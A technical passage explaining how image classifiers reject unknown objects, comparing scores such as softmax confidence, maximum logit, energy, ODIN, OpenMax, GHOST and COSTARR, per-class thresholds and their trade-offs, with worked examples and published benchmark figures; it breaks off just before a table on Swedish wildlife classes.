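A threshold of 0.6 on softmax confidence (Chow's rule, applied to a neural network) accepts the chair and rejects the fluffy dog, because the classifier splits the dog's probability between two similar classes. A threshold of 5 on either of the other scores rejects the chair and accepts the dog. All three scores also accept the fox, which should be rejected.

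Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argue that cases like the fluffy dog become common when a network has hundreds or thousands of classes, and therefore recommend the maximum logit. They took networks trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and tested them on photographs of species outside those categories. For a convolutional network, the average AUROC over ten groups of organisms was 54.6% with softmax confidence and 63.2% with the maximum logit. For amphibians, the figures were 40.1% and 48.3%, both worse than guessing.

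The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the softmax confidence, so it is close to the maximum logit when the confidence is high. The two scores differ most when all the logits are equal. In a network with 1,000 classes, an image whose logits are all 5 has an energy score of 11.9. An image with one logit of 10 and the rest at 0 has a lower score, 10.04, even though it fits one class far better than the others.

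### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, developers set aside some known images that the network did not train on, say 1,000. They compute each image's score and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To reject 5% of these images, they set the threshold at the 51st-lowest score, so the 50 images below it fail and the other 950 pass. Using training images instead would make the threshold too high, because networks are usually more confident on images they have already seen.

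About 95% of new images of known classes will then pass, as long as they come from the same source as the 1,000. The random choice of those 1,000 images typically shifts that figure by about 0.7 percentage points. A new camera or a different mix of classes can shift it much more.

This procedure uses no unknown images, so it doesn't limit how many of them pass. That share depends on their scores, which can fall anywhere. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) set a 95% threshold on the softmax confidence of an ImageNet classifier, then tested it on images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier accepted 7% of the gramophone images and all the Galápagos fur seal images.

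The threshold can also be low. For two of their ImageNet classifiers, it was a softmax confidence of 0.38, because the classifiers gave low confidence to many of the known images that had to pass.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

In a 2017 conference paper, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting unknown images, and researchers still compare new methods with it. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) measured how well the baseline worked on networks of that time. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was between 34% and 41% on five sets of unknown photographs. For the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, FPR95 was between 68% and 85%.

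Their own method, ODIN, changes the softmax calculation and the image. The first change is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

This never changes the label, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence.

| T | Chair | Fluffy dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.374 | 0.405 |
| 1,000 | 0.3337 | 0.3342 |

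Both confidences approach one third as T grows, but the dog overtakes the chair. Liang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for large T. If G is the sum of the gaps between the highest logit and each of the others, then with K classes:

confidence ≈ 1 / (K − G/T)

The chair's gaps are 1.0 and 2.6, so G is 3.6. The dog's are 0.2 and 7.2, so G is 7.4. At T = 1 the small gap between dog and cat dominates the result, whereas at high temperatures every gap counts equally. Liang and colleagues found that known images often have logits like the fluffy dog's, with some classes close to the top class and others far below it. The lower logits of unknown images were closer together.

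ODIN's second change is to shift every pixel value by a small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the confidence S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ ln S(x))

∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast ln S changes with each pixel. For a small ε, the shift raises ln S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose a known and an unknown image both have a confidence of 0.60, but the sum is 200 for the known image and 50 for the unknown one. With an ε of 0.0014, ln S rises by 0.28 for the known image and 0.07 for the unknown one, so their confidences become about 0.79 and 0.64. A threshold of 0.7 now separates them. The method relies on known images having larger gradients than unknown ones with the same confidence, and Liang and colleagues found that they usually do.

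ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.8% to 17.3% on CIFAR-100 when the unknown images were small patches cropped from TinyImageNet photographs. When the testers shrank the whole photographs instead, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 82.2% to 44.3%. Both sets of unknown images came from the same collection, so much of ODIN's success depended on how the testers had prepared them.

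In a harder test without such differences, Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

Liang and colleagues also gave ODIN some help by tuning T and ε on 1,000 images from each unknown dataset before testing on the rest of that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their comparison because they didn't want any method to have access to the test's kind of unknown in advance.

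### NINCO and the problem of hidden known objects

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many things that test photographs meant to show only unknown objects often contain a known one. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They found known objects in 59.5% of the images from a set of photographs of places, and in 57.0% of those from the species photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. Detectors therefore scored low on the species test partly because they were penalized for correctly accepting images of known objects.

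Such images put better classifiers at a disadvantage. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contained oranges, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network was counted as correct because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image.

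Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images of 64 unknown classes, and checked every image by eye. The table gives FPR95 for some of these classes with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Other researchers had first trained this transformer on ImageNet-21K. The last column uses the Mahalanobis distance from the feature vector to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes.

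| Unknown class | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Marbled newt | 90% | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Chicken quesadilla | 86% | 95% | 97% | 73% |
| Donut | 81% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| Windsor chair | 97% | 41% | 25% | 16% |
| Sky | 22% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Gramophone | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 64 classes | 52% | 38% | 37% | 28% |

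The hardest unknown classes mostly resemble a known class. The network often mistook fur seals for sea lions, donuts for bagels and quesadillas for burritos. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of training images per class, so class size is unlikely to explain these mistakes. The pictures contain enough information to avoid some of them. A similar network with ImageNet-21K's larger set of labels, which includes "fur seal", labeled 92% of the fur seals correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

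Nearly all the Windsor chairs passed the softmax confidence threshold, but three quarters failed the energy score threshold. So for most of these chairs, one class stood out from the rest even though the logits as a whole were unusually low. Softmax discards this information about the logits' overall size.

However, the best score depends on the network. The next table gives the average FPR95 on NINCO for seven networks that all finished their training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

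| Network | Earlier training | Accuracy on known classes | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 52% | 38% | 37% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 47% | 41% | 43% |
| Vision transformer | Web images with captions | 86.6% | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| EfficientNet | 300 million other images | 86.8% | 63% | 56% | 62% |
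| Vision transformer | None | 81.1% | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | None | 84.4% | 65% | 72% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4% | 72% | 74% | 78% |

The maximum logit and the energy score were clearly better than softmax confidence for the two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the energy score was much worse for ConvNeXt without pretraining. Pretraining on a larger dataset generally helped, though the kind of dataset mattered a lot. These networks date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

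The Mahalanobis distance gave the best result, 28% with the vision transformer, but it was less reliable on other networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried simple artificial images, such as plain black squares, which a camera fault could easily produce. Both versions of ConvNeXt accepted every black image with the Mahalanobis distance and none with softmax confidence. However, the version without earlier training accepted 60% of images with random horizontal stripes when using softmax confidence.

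### New objects and changed conditions

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove differences in style and source between known and unknown images, such as those that helped ODIN with the cropped patches. They took the unknown images from ImageNet-21K, which were collected in the same way as the known ones. They removed classes that overlapped with known classes. They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's biological categories overlap in inconsistent ways. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

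They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. They also tested whether the scores could separate unknown objects in ordinary photographs from known objects in blurred or otherwise damaged photographs, artistic renditions, and sketches. The table gives AUROC, with the known objects as the ones to accept.

| Known images | Unknown images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
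|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Another source (OpenImage-O) | 84.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-OOD | 79.8% | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Damaged photographs | ImageNet-OOD | 55.5% | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Artistic renditions | ImageNet-OOD | 48.0% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| Sketches | ImageNet-OOD | 46.4% | 41.0% | 39.9% |

The maximum logit beat softmax confidence by 3.3 points when the unknown images came from a different source than ImageNet, but by only 0.7 points when they came from the same source. None of the newer scores gained a full point on ImageNet-OOD. Changing the score also helped little on NINCO for networks that had not been pretrained on a larger dataset.

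Every figure in the last two rows is below 50%, so a sketch of a known object usually scored lower than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax confidence was the least affected. If the raincoat changed the picture as much as a sketch does, a threshold on any of the three scores would tend to reject the dog in the raincoat before the fox.

Even a mild change can have this effect. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still labeled it correctly, and the softmax confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. But the photograph's energy score, which had been higher than the scores of 99% of the unknown images, was now higher than those of only 84%.

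Rejecting a sketch can be correct, since classifiers mislabel many sketches. Yang and colleagues therefore reran the tests, this time aiming to accept only images that the classifier labels correctly. Softmax confidence now beat all eight newer scores on every test, and reached 76.8% on sketches. They also found that the maximum logit had made its small gain on ImageNet-OOD by ranking mislabelled known images higher than softmax confidence did, while ranking unknown images about the same. That is not an improvement for a developer who wants to avoid wrong labels.

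*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared a larger group of scores on a small convolutional network and a pretrained vision transformer. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as known data, and sorted the unknown datasets into near, middle and far by their similarity to the known images. Softmax confidence and closely related scores were among the best on both networks for catching known images that the network had mislabelled.

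The best scores for detecting unknown images differed between the networks. On the convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit did well on near unknowns, while scores based on distances or typical class patterns did better on other unknowns. On the vision transformer, the most consistent scores used gradients or measured how well a compressed version of the feature vector could reproduce the original. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than how sophisticated the score is. They caution that the results may not hold for larger or newer networks.

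### Whether better classifiers reject better

If the features matter most, a developer might gain more by improving the classifier than by looking for a better score. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Open-Set Recognition*. Across the standard small tests, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for unknown ones. Part of this correlation may arise only because some datasets are harder than others in both respects, since the figure combines results from handwritten digits and photographs.

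Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and slightly softened target labels. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7%, and using the maximum logit instead gave 83.0%. They then applied the same training changes to a leading specialised method, which trains on artificial features that stand in for unknown objects. Its average AUROC over six tests was within 0.03 percentage points of the ordinary classifier's with the maximum logit.

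Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. Cross-entropy training would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier given unlimited data, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, and their low confidence to be a more reliable warning. But calibration is defined only on images of known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still label every fox a dog with full confidence if foxes are not one of those classes.

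A simpler explanation may be that the threshold changes. A more accurate classifier assigns low confidence to fewer known images, so the threshold that accepts 95% of known images can be higher. If the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6, every unknown image with a confidence between those values is now rejected instead of accepted, even if the network's confidence in it is the same as before.

On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones, though it was close to 1 among ResNet networks alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found known objects in 42% of the images in the similar group and 53% of those in the less similar group. Accurate networks are penalised for recognising these objects, so images without them might have given higher correlations.

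NINCO allows a cleaner check and supports the claim only in part. With softmax confidence as the score, more accurate networks tended to accept fewer unknown images, but there were large exceptions. The EfficientNet in the table above was slightly more accurate than the ConvNeXt with earlier training (86.8% against 86.3%), yet it accepted 63% of the unknown images, compared with 47% for the ConvNeXt. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used the best score for each network, the linear relation with accuracy disappeared. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes then all performed about equally well, whatever their accuracy.

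So improving the classifier is a sensible first step, especially if it is poorly trained, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to which of two good networks is better at rejecting unknown objects.

### When unknown objects are rare

FPR95 and AUROC don't depend on how common unknown objects are, but the share of rejected images that are really unknown does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are unknown. Its threshold accepts 95% of the known images and 30% of the unknown ones, and that 30% is close to the best average on NINCO. The system rejects 495 of the 9,900 known images and 70 of the 100 unknown ones, so only 70 of the 565 rejected images are unknown.

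Only 70 of the 565 rejected images, or 12%, show unknown objects. The table compares this with a system that works equally well where 20% of the images show unknown objects.

| | 1% unknown | 20% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known images rejected | 495 | 400 |
| Unknown images rejected | 70 | 1,400 |
| Share of rejected images that are unknown | 12% | 78% |
| Unknown images accepted | 30 | 600 |
| Share of accepted images that are unknown | 0.3% | 7.3% |

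In the first case, the reviewer mostly checks known images, so the developers may be tempted to lower the threshold. If they lower it until 99% of known images pass, the system will reject only 99 known images but accept more unknown ones.

Unknown images often receive the same few labels, as the bivalves labeled "gastropod" did in the plankton study. The 30 accepted images among 9,435 would be harmless if they were spread over many labels, but they can make a single label unreliable. Suppose all 30 receive the label of a rare class with only 50 genuine images, all of which are accepted and labeled correctly. Then 30 of the 80 images with that label, or 38%, are mislabeled.

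## Rejection with a separate limit for each class

A detector can reject most unknown images and still accept many of those the classifier labels with high confidence. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others. With a threshold on softmax confidence, it accepted 16.3% of all images of unknown species, but 44.2% of those with confidence of at least 0.9.

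The threshold must have been above 0.9, because otherwise every image in the high-confidence group would have passed. The accepted images are therefore the same in both percentages, which together imply that about 37% of the unknown images had a confidence of at least 0.9. Even this strict threshold let many of them through, and it rejected 23.8% of the known birds.

A stronger network doesn't necessarily help. In a test on aircraft types, Chen and colleagues replaced an older network with DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels. The system then accepted and correctly labelled 50% of known aircraft, up from 10%, but it also accepted 87% of high-confidence unknown aircraft, up from 48%.

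Softmax confidence only compares the known classes with one another, so an unknown bird can get a confidence near 1 for "nighthawk" even if it clearly differs from every nighthawk in the training data. Developers can instead check the image against the predicted class alone, as typicality does, and give each class its own limit. A class whose members vary a lot needs a looser limit, which can let more unknown objects through.

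### Checking the predicted class

Chen and colleagues call their method EGUR-A. It takes the label from an ordinary classifier, then measures the distance d from the image's feature vector to the nearest training images of that class. The support for the label is:

support = 1 − d/τ_c

Negative support values count as zero. The limit τ_c comes from known images and differs between classes. Suppose the limit is 2 for "Persian cat" and 6 for "dog", and an image lies 3 units from the nearest training images of its predicted class. The support is then 0 if the predicted class is "Persian cat" and 0.5 if it is "dog".

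EGUR-A makes three more checks:

- No other class should be nearly as close.
- Most of the nearest training images should have the predicted label.
- The mean of the predicted class should be clearly closer than any other class mean.

It keeps only the lowest of the four scores, so a good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. It then combines this score with the residual, which doesn't depend on the classes and measures how far the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which known images vary.

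The aircraft test suggests that the separate limits matter. Using the four class checks without the residual, the system accepted 24.1% of the high-confidence unknown aircraft. With limits common to all classes, it accepted 57.7%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the version with separate limits also rejected more of the known aircraft, 70% compared with 65%. Either rejection rate would be too high for most applications.

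The next table compares the full method with softmax confidence. Chen and colleagues adjusted the softmax threshold so that both methods reject the same share of known images.

| Test | Known images rejected | All unknowns accepted: softmax | All unknowns accepted: EGUR-A | High-confidence unknowns accepted: softmax | High-confidence unknowns accepted: EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 9.7% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 19.8% |
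| Aircraft | 70% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, 500 known classes | 24% | 24.1% | 12.7% | 84.7% | 33.6% |

On the bird data, EGUR-A accepted more unknown images overall but fewer of those the classifier labeled with high confidence. This trade-off makes sense if people review the uncertain labels and act on the confident ones without checking.

The class checks were much more useful on the birds than on ImageNet. EGUR-A sets their weight using only known images, which gave 80% for birds and 20% for ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues gave the class checks all the weight on ImageNet, the system accepted 51.0% of the high-confidence unknowns instead of 33.6%. They suggest that 500 classes overlap too much in feature space for a class's surroundings to be informative.

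### Open-space risk

A limit on distance prevents a class from claiming the empty space around it. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, define the open-space risk of a known class C as a ratio:

R = ∫_O f_C(x) dx / ∫_S f_C(x) dx

In the simplest case, f_C(x) is 1 where the system gives the label C and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, far from the training data, and S is a ball that contains O and all the training examples of C. The ratio is the share of the space labelled C that lies far from the data.

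Suppose the training examples of dogs cover 10 units of a line, but the classifier labels 60 units "dog". The open-space risk is 50/60, or 83%. If a limit shrinks the labelled stretch to 12 units, the risk falls to 2/12, or 17%.

A class with a low risk can still accept many unknown objects. The ratio measures space, and real objects may lie mostly among the training examples rather than in open space. A broader class might cover 40 units and have a labelled stretch of 48. Its risk is also 17%, but it accepts four times as much of the line.

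The Extreme Value Machine, the method of Rudd and colleagues, sets a limit around individual training examples. For each example, it finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves the distances to them. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the smallest of these half-distances. The probability that a new point belongs with the example is then:

Ψ = e^(−(d/λ)^κ)

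d is the distance between the two points, and λ and κ come from the fitted curve. The probability falls towards zero about halfway to the other classes. For a dog photograph 4 units from the nearest cats, it nears zero about 2 units away, and for a truck photograph 10 units from the nearest cats and dogs, about 5 units away. Classes far from their neighbours therefore have the widest limits, even if their members are all alike.

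### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) sets each class's limit from that class's own members. Its method, OpenMax, treats an image's whole list of logits as the image's position. For each class, OpenMax averages the positions of the training images that the network labels correctly, then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from that mean. For ImageNet, Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest distances per class.

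The fitted curve converts a new image's distance from a class mean into the probability that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax moves that fraction of the class's logit to an extra class, "unknown", and then applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one.

The fox in the previous section had logits of 5.0 for cat, 9.0 for dog and 0.0 for truck. For simplicity, this example adjusts only the highest logit (Bendale and Boult adjust the top ten).

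| Outlier probability for dog | Dog logit | "Unknown" logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | dog, 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 | unknown, 0.90 |

OpenMax could well label a real fox "dog". Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a close variant of a known one, so they also keep a threshold on the final probability.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open-space risk in the space of logits. The most variable classes still get the loosest limits, because their 20 farthest training images lie farther from the class mean.

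The test of OpenMax combined 50,000 known ImageNet images, 15,000 images of unknown categories and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these correctly than softmax confidence did at its best threshold. Half of the images it should have rejected were artificial, so this gain may overstate how well it catches real unknown objects. According to *GHOST*, later large-scale tests found OpenMax less effective than some simple baselines. The paper also warns that a single mislabelled training image can dominate a curve fitted to the most extreme distances.

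### Mahalanobis distance with shared or separate covariance

A Mahalanobis detector rejects an image that lies too many standard deviations from the nearest class mean. Its treatment of a broad class depends on whether it uses each class's own standard deviations or ones shared by all classes.

In the section on probability models, class A had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. If both classes share the average variance of 8.5, each has a standard deviation of 2.9. The table shows the effect of a limit of 1.96 standard deviations.

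| Covariance | Reach of A | Reach of B | Members of A beyond the limit | Members of B beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5.7 units | 5.7 units | almost none | 15% |
| Separate | 2.0 units | 7.8 units | 5% | 5% |

With a shared covariance, the classifier accepts objects nearly three times as far from the tight class's center as necessary, and it wrongly rejects 15% of the broad class's members. Separate covariances even out the false rejections by setting the broad class's limit four times as far from its center as the tight class's limit.

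The detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO used the same covariance matrix for every class, so it did well with the vision transformer without limits suited to each class. When there are too few images to estimate a full covariance matrix for each class, developers can use a diagonal covariance, which keeps one variance per feature and ignores how features vary together.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the aircraft. The diagonal detector accepted 37.2% of the high-confidence unknowns, compared with 24.1% for EGUR-A's four class checks at almost the same rate of false rejections. The diagonal detector may have done worse partly because it ignores the correlations between features.

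### GHOST divides the logit by the deviation

GHOST, a method named after its paper, also stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every feature of every class. It adds up how far the image deviates from the mean of its predicted class, then divides the logit z of that class by the total:

s = Σ_d |f_d − μ_d| / σ_d

score = z / s

Suppose an image has a logit of 9 and differs from the class mean by 2 in each of three features. If the class is broad, with standard deviations of 2, then s is 3 and the score is 3. If the class is tight, with standard deviations of 0.5, then s is 12 and the score is 0.75. A threshold of 1.5 accepts the image for the broad class and rejects it for the tight one.

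GHOST uses the same threshold for every class, but dividing by s achieves much of what separate limits would. If the features are Gaussian, each feature of a genuine member deviates from the class mean by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, however broad the class is. With 1,280 features, s therefore averages about 1,020 for genuine members of every class. This makes scores more comparable across classes, although classes can still differ in their typical logits.

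The paper measured how evenly each method treated the classes, using a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each method, the researchers chose the threshold that accepted 10% of the unknown images. They calculated the share of each class's images that the system accepted and labelled correctly. The table gives the coefficient of variation of these shares (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Lower values mean that the method treated the classes more evenly.

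| Unknown images | GHOST | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-21K, less similar classes | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-21K, more similar classes | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

If the average share were 70%, a coefficient of variation of 0.21 would mean a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across classes, and 0.45 would mean about 32 points.

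The GHOST paper also compares the 10% of classes that the network labels most accurately with the 10% it labels least accurately. As the threshold on softmax confidence rose, the difficult classes lost correct labels much faster than the easy ones. With GHOST, both groups lost them at about the same rate. But difficult classes aren't necessarily broad ones, and the paper doesn't report which labels the accepted unknown images received.

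GHOST also separated known from unknown images better overall. On NINCO, its AUROC was 91%, compared with 83% for softmax confidence and 79% for the maximum logit. It did less well with DenseNet-121, an older network in which 8.3% of the feature distributions failed a test for being Gaussian, compared with 2.8% for the vision transformer.

### COSTARR and the features that a class ignores

The familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer holds that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the final layer is part of the cause. Under their attenuation hypothesis, features that don't help to recognise dogs get weights near zero for "dog", so they barely affect that class's logit, however strongly they are activated.

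Suppose a network has three features, for legs, fur and wheels, and its weights for "dog" are (1, 1, 0). The average dog has the feature vector (3, 4, 0), and a toy dog on wheels has (3, 4, 5). Both get a "dog" logit of 7 because the weight for wheels is zero.

COSTARR therefore joins two lists, the original features and the features after multiplication by the weights. It then computes the cosine of the angle between this joined list and the average joined list for the predicted class.

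| | Joined list | Cosine with the dog average |
|---|---|---|
| Average dog | (3, 4, 0, 3, 4, 0) | 1.00 |
| Toy dog on wheels | (3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 0) | 0.82 |

The method rescales the cosine and the highest logit to the range 0 to 1, then multiplies them. The toy dog now scores lower than the average dog, even though their logits are equal.

Rabinowitz and colleagues give an example from a network trained on ImageNet. For one class, the average logit was 8.96 on 40 known images and 8.14 on the 40 NINCO images that the network most confidently put in that class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, a much clearer separation.

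Across five networks, the area under the OSCR curve on NINCO was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with COSTARR than with softmax confidence. The evidence for combining both lists is weaker. On an older network, ResNet-50, the original features alone reached 68.1%, the multiplied features alone 36.5% and the full method 69.9%. On a newer network, Hiera-H, the three scores were 80.9%, 80.7% and 81.2%, so either list alone did nearly as well as the full method. The main comparison leaves out GHOST, whose paper reports about the same results as COSTARR on two of the five networks.

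COSTARR stores an average for each class but no measure of spread. Members of a broad class tend to point in more varied directions, so they often have a lower cosine with their class average. With a single threshold, the method would tend to reject more known members of a broad class than of a tight one, which is the opposite of giving the broad class a looser limit.

### Separate thresholds on the same score

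Developers can also use an ordinary score, such as the maximum logit, with a different threshold for each label. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) grouped known images by the label they received and set each threshold to accept 95% of its group. The table compares this with a single 95% threshold on the maximum logit. Each range runs from the lowest acceptance rate for any label to the highest.

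| Known classes | Known images accepted, one threshold | Known images accepted, separate thresholds | Unknown images accepted, one threshold | Unknown images accepted, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 42% |
| 43 traffic signs | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% | 65% |

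With a single threshold for all classes, the ImageNet classifier wrongly rejected 27% of the known images with one label and none with another. Separate thresholds removed most of this difference, but the classifier then accepted more unknown images. With the Mahalanobis distance, separate thresholds raised the share of unknown images accepted from 45% to 47% when CIFAR-10 was the known data, but lowered it from 70% to 67% when CIFAR-100 was.

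The acceptance rates with separate thresholds look too even across classes to predict the rates on new images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, but it was 0.03 points. Guarrera and colleagues probably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds, and the rates would vary more on new images.

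Separate thresholds also keep the rate of false rejections near 5% for every label when the mix of known classes changes. A single threshold keeps its overall rate only as long as easy and difficult classes appear in the same proportions as before.

### The cost for a broad class

Separate thresholds reduce false acceptances in some classes and increase them in others. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, one tight and one broad. Scores for known images have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 in the tight class, and a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2 in the broad class. Scores for unknown images have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, whichever label the images receive. All three distributions are Gaussian.

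A single threshold of 6.44 accepts 95% of the known images. Accepting 95% of each class separately requires a threshold of 10.36 for the tight class and 5.71 for the broad one.

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Known tight images rejected | almost none | 5% |
| Known broad images rejected | 10% | 5% |
| Unknowns labelled tight, accepted | 65% | 1% |
| Unknowns labelled broad, accepted | 65% | 80% |

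The effect on the total accepted depends on which labels the unknown images receive. If 1,000 unknown images are split evenly between the two labels, the single threshold accepts about 646 and the separate thresholds accept about 409. If 900 of them receive the broad label, the single threshold still accepts about 646, but the separate thresholds accept about 726.

To find where the two systems are equal, let q be the share of unknown images that receive the broad label:

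0.805q + 0.013(1 − q) = 0.646

This gives a q of about 0.80. If the broad class attracts more than 80% of the unknown images, separate thresholds accept more of them overall than a single shared threshold does. Developers therefore need to count how many unknown images receive each label, which FPR95 and AUROC don't show.

Even when separate thresholds reduce the total number of unknown images accepted, most of those still accepted get the same label. In the case with 500 unknown images per label, about 403 of the 409 accepted images are labelled as the broad class. With a single threshold, the accepted images are split evenly between the two labels.

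The broad class would need a stricter threshold, 8.92, to accept only 10% of the unknown images that receive its label, but that threshold would also reject 48% of the class's genuine members. The two groups' scores overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well, so the developers would need a better score or better features.

The example assumes that a broad class has lower and more variable scores than a tight one. That is plausible, but Guarrera and colleagues didn't measure the spread of their classes. They also didn't report which labels the accepted unknown images received, so their ImageNet result doesn't show whether the extra false acceptances went to broad classes.

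### Classes with few images

Setting a separate limit for each class also requires enough images of that class. If a class has only 20 images, a limit meant to reject 5% of them depends on the lowest one or two scores, so one unusual photograph can change it a lot. Guarrera and colleagues mention this problem and leave it for future work.

Distances to class means have the same weakness. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, asked how much a detector's score for an image would change if its developers had happened to collect different training images. They studied a detector based on the distance to the nearest class mean, with an extra penalty for images close to the overall mean. For images where the penalty plays no part, the standard deviation of the score is approximately:

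T ≈ σ_u / √n

Here n is the number of reference images in the assigned class, and σ_u is the spread of that class in the direction of the new image. A class twice as broad in that direction needs four times as many images to give equally stable scores.

Lee and Kang tested the formula on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with between 80 and 4,693 reference images per class. Its predictions explained 92% of the variation in instability, but only 28% when they replaced the true counts with the average count. Because rare lesions might also differ from common ones in other ways, they then assigned reference counts at random to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that the counts still mattered.

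A decision could change more easily when the instability, T, is larger. If s is the score and t is the threshold, the probability that a new set of reference images would reverse the decision is about Φ(−|s − t|/T), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. For a spread of 6 and a score 0.5 away from the threshold, 4,693 reference images give a T of 0.09, and a reversal is practically impossible. With 80 images, T is 0.67 and the probability is 23%. The formula treats the threshold as fixed, so it omits the uncertainty that would come from estimating the threshold from the same few images.

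A stable decision can still be wrong. Lee and Kang found that images far from the known classes tended to lie in directions where those classes vary little, which makes the images' scores more stable. The detector's decisions could therefore be consistent for a chair but inconsistent for an unusual photograph of a rare lesion.

A test on wildlife photographs suggests that a small class can fare badly. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, trained one classifier on African animals and another on Swedish ones, then tested both on animals from other groups. OpenMax and softmax confidence did about equally well overall, with AUROCs of 92.5% and 93.1% respectively for the African classifier, and 91.6% and 91.2% for the Swedish one.

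The results for individual species differed much more. The table shows the accuracy after rejection for four of the Swedish classes. The image counts include only the training images.

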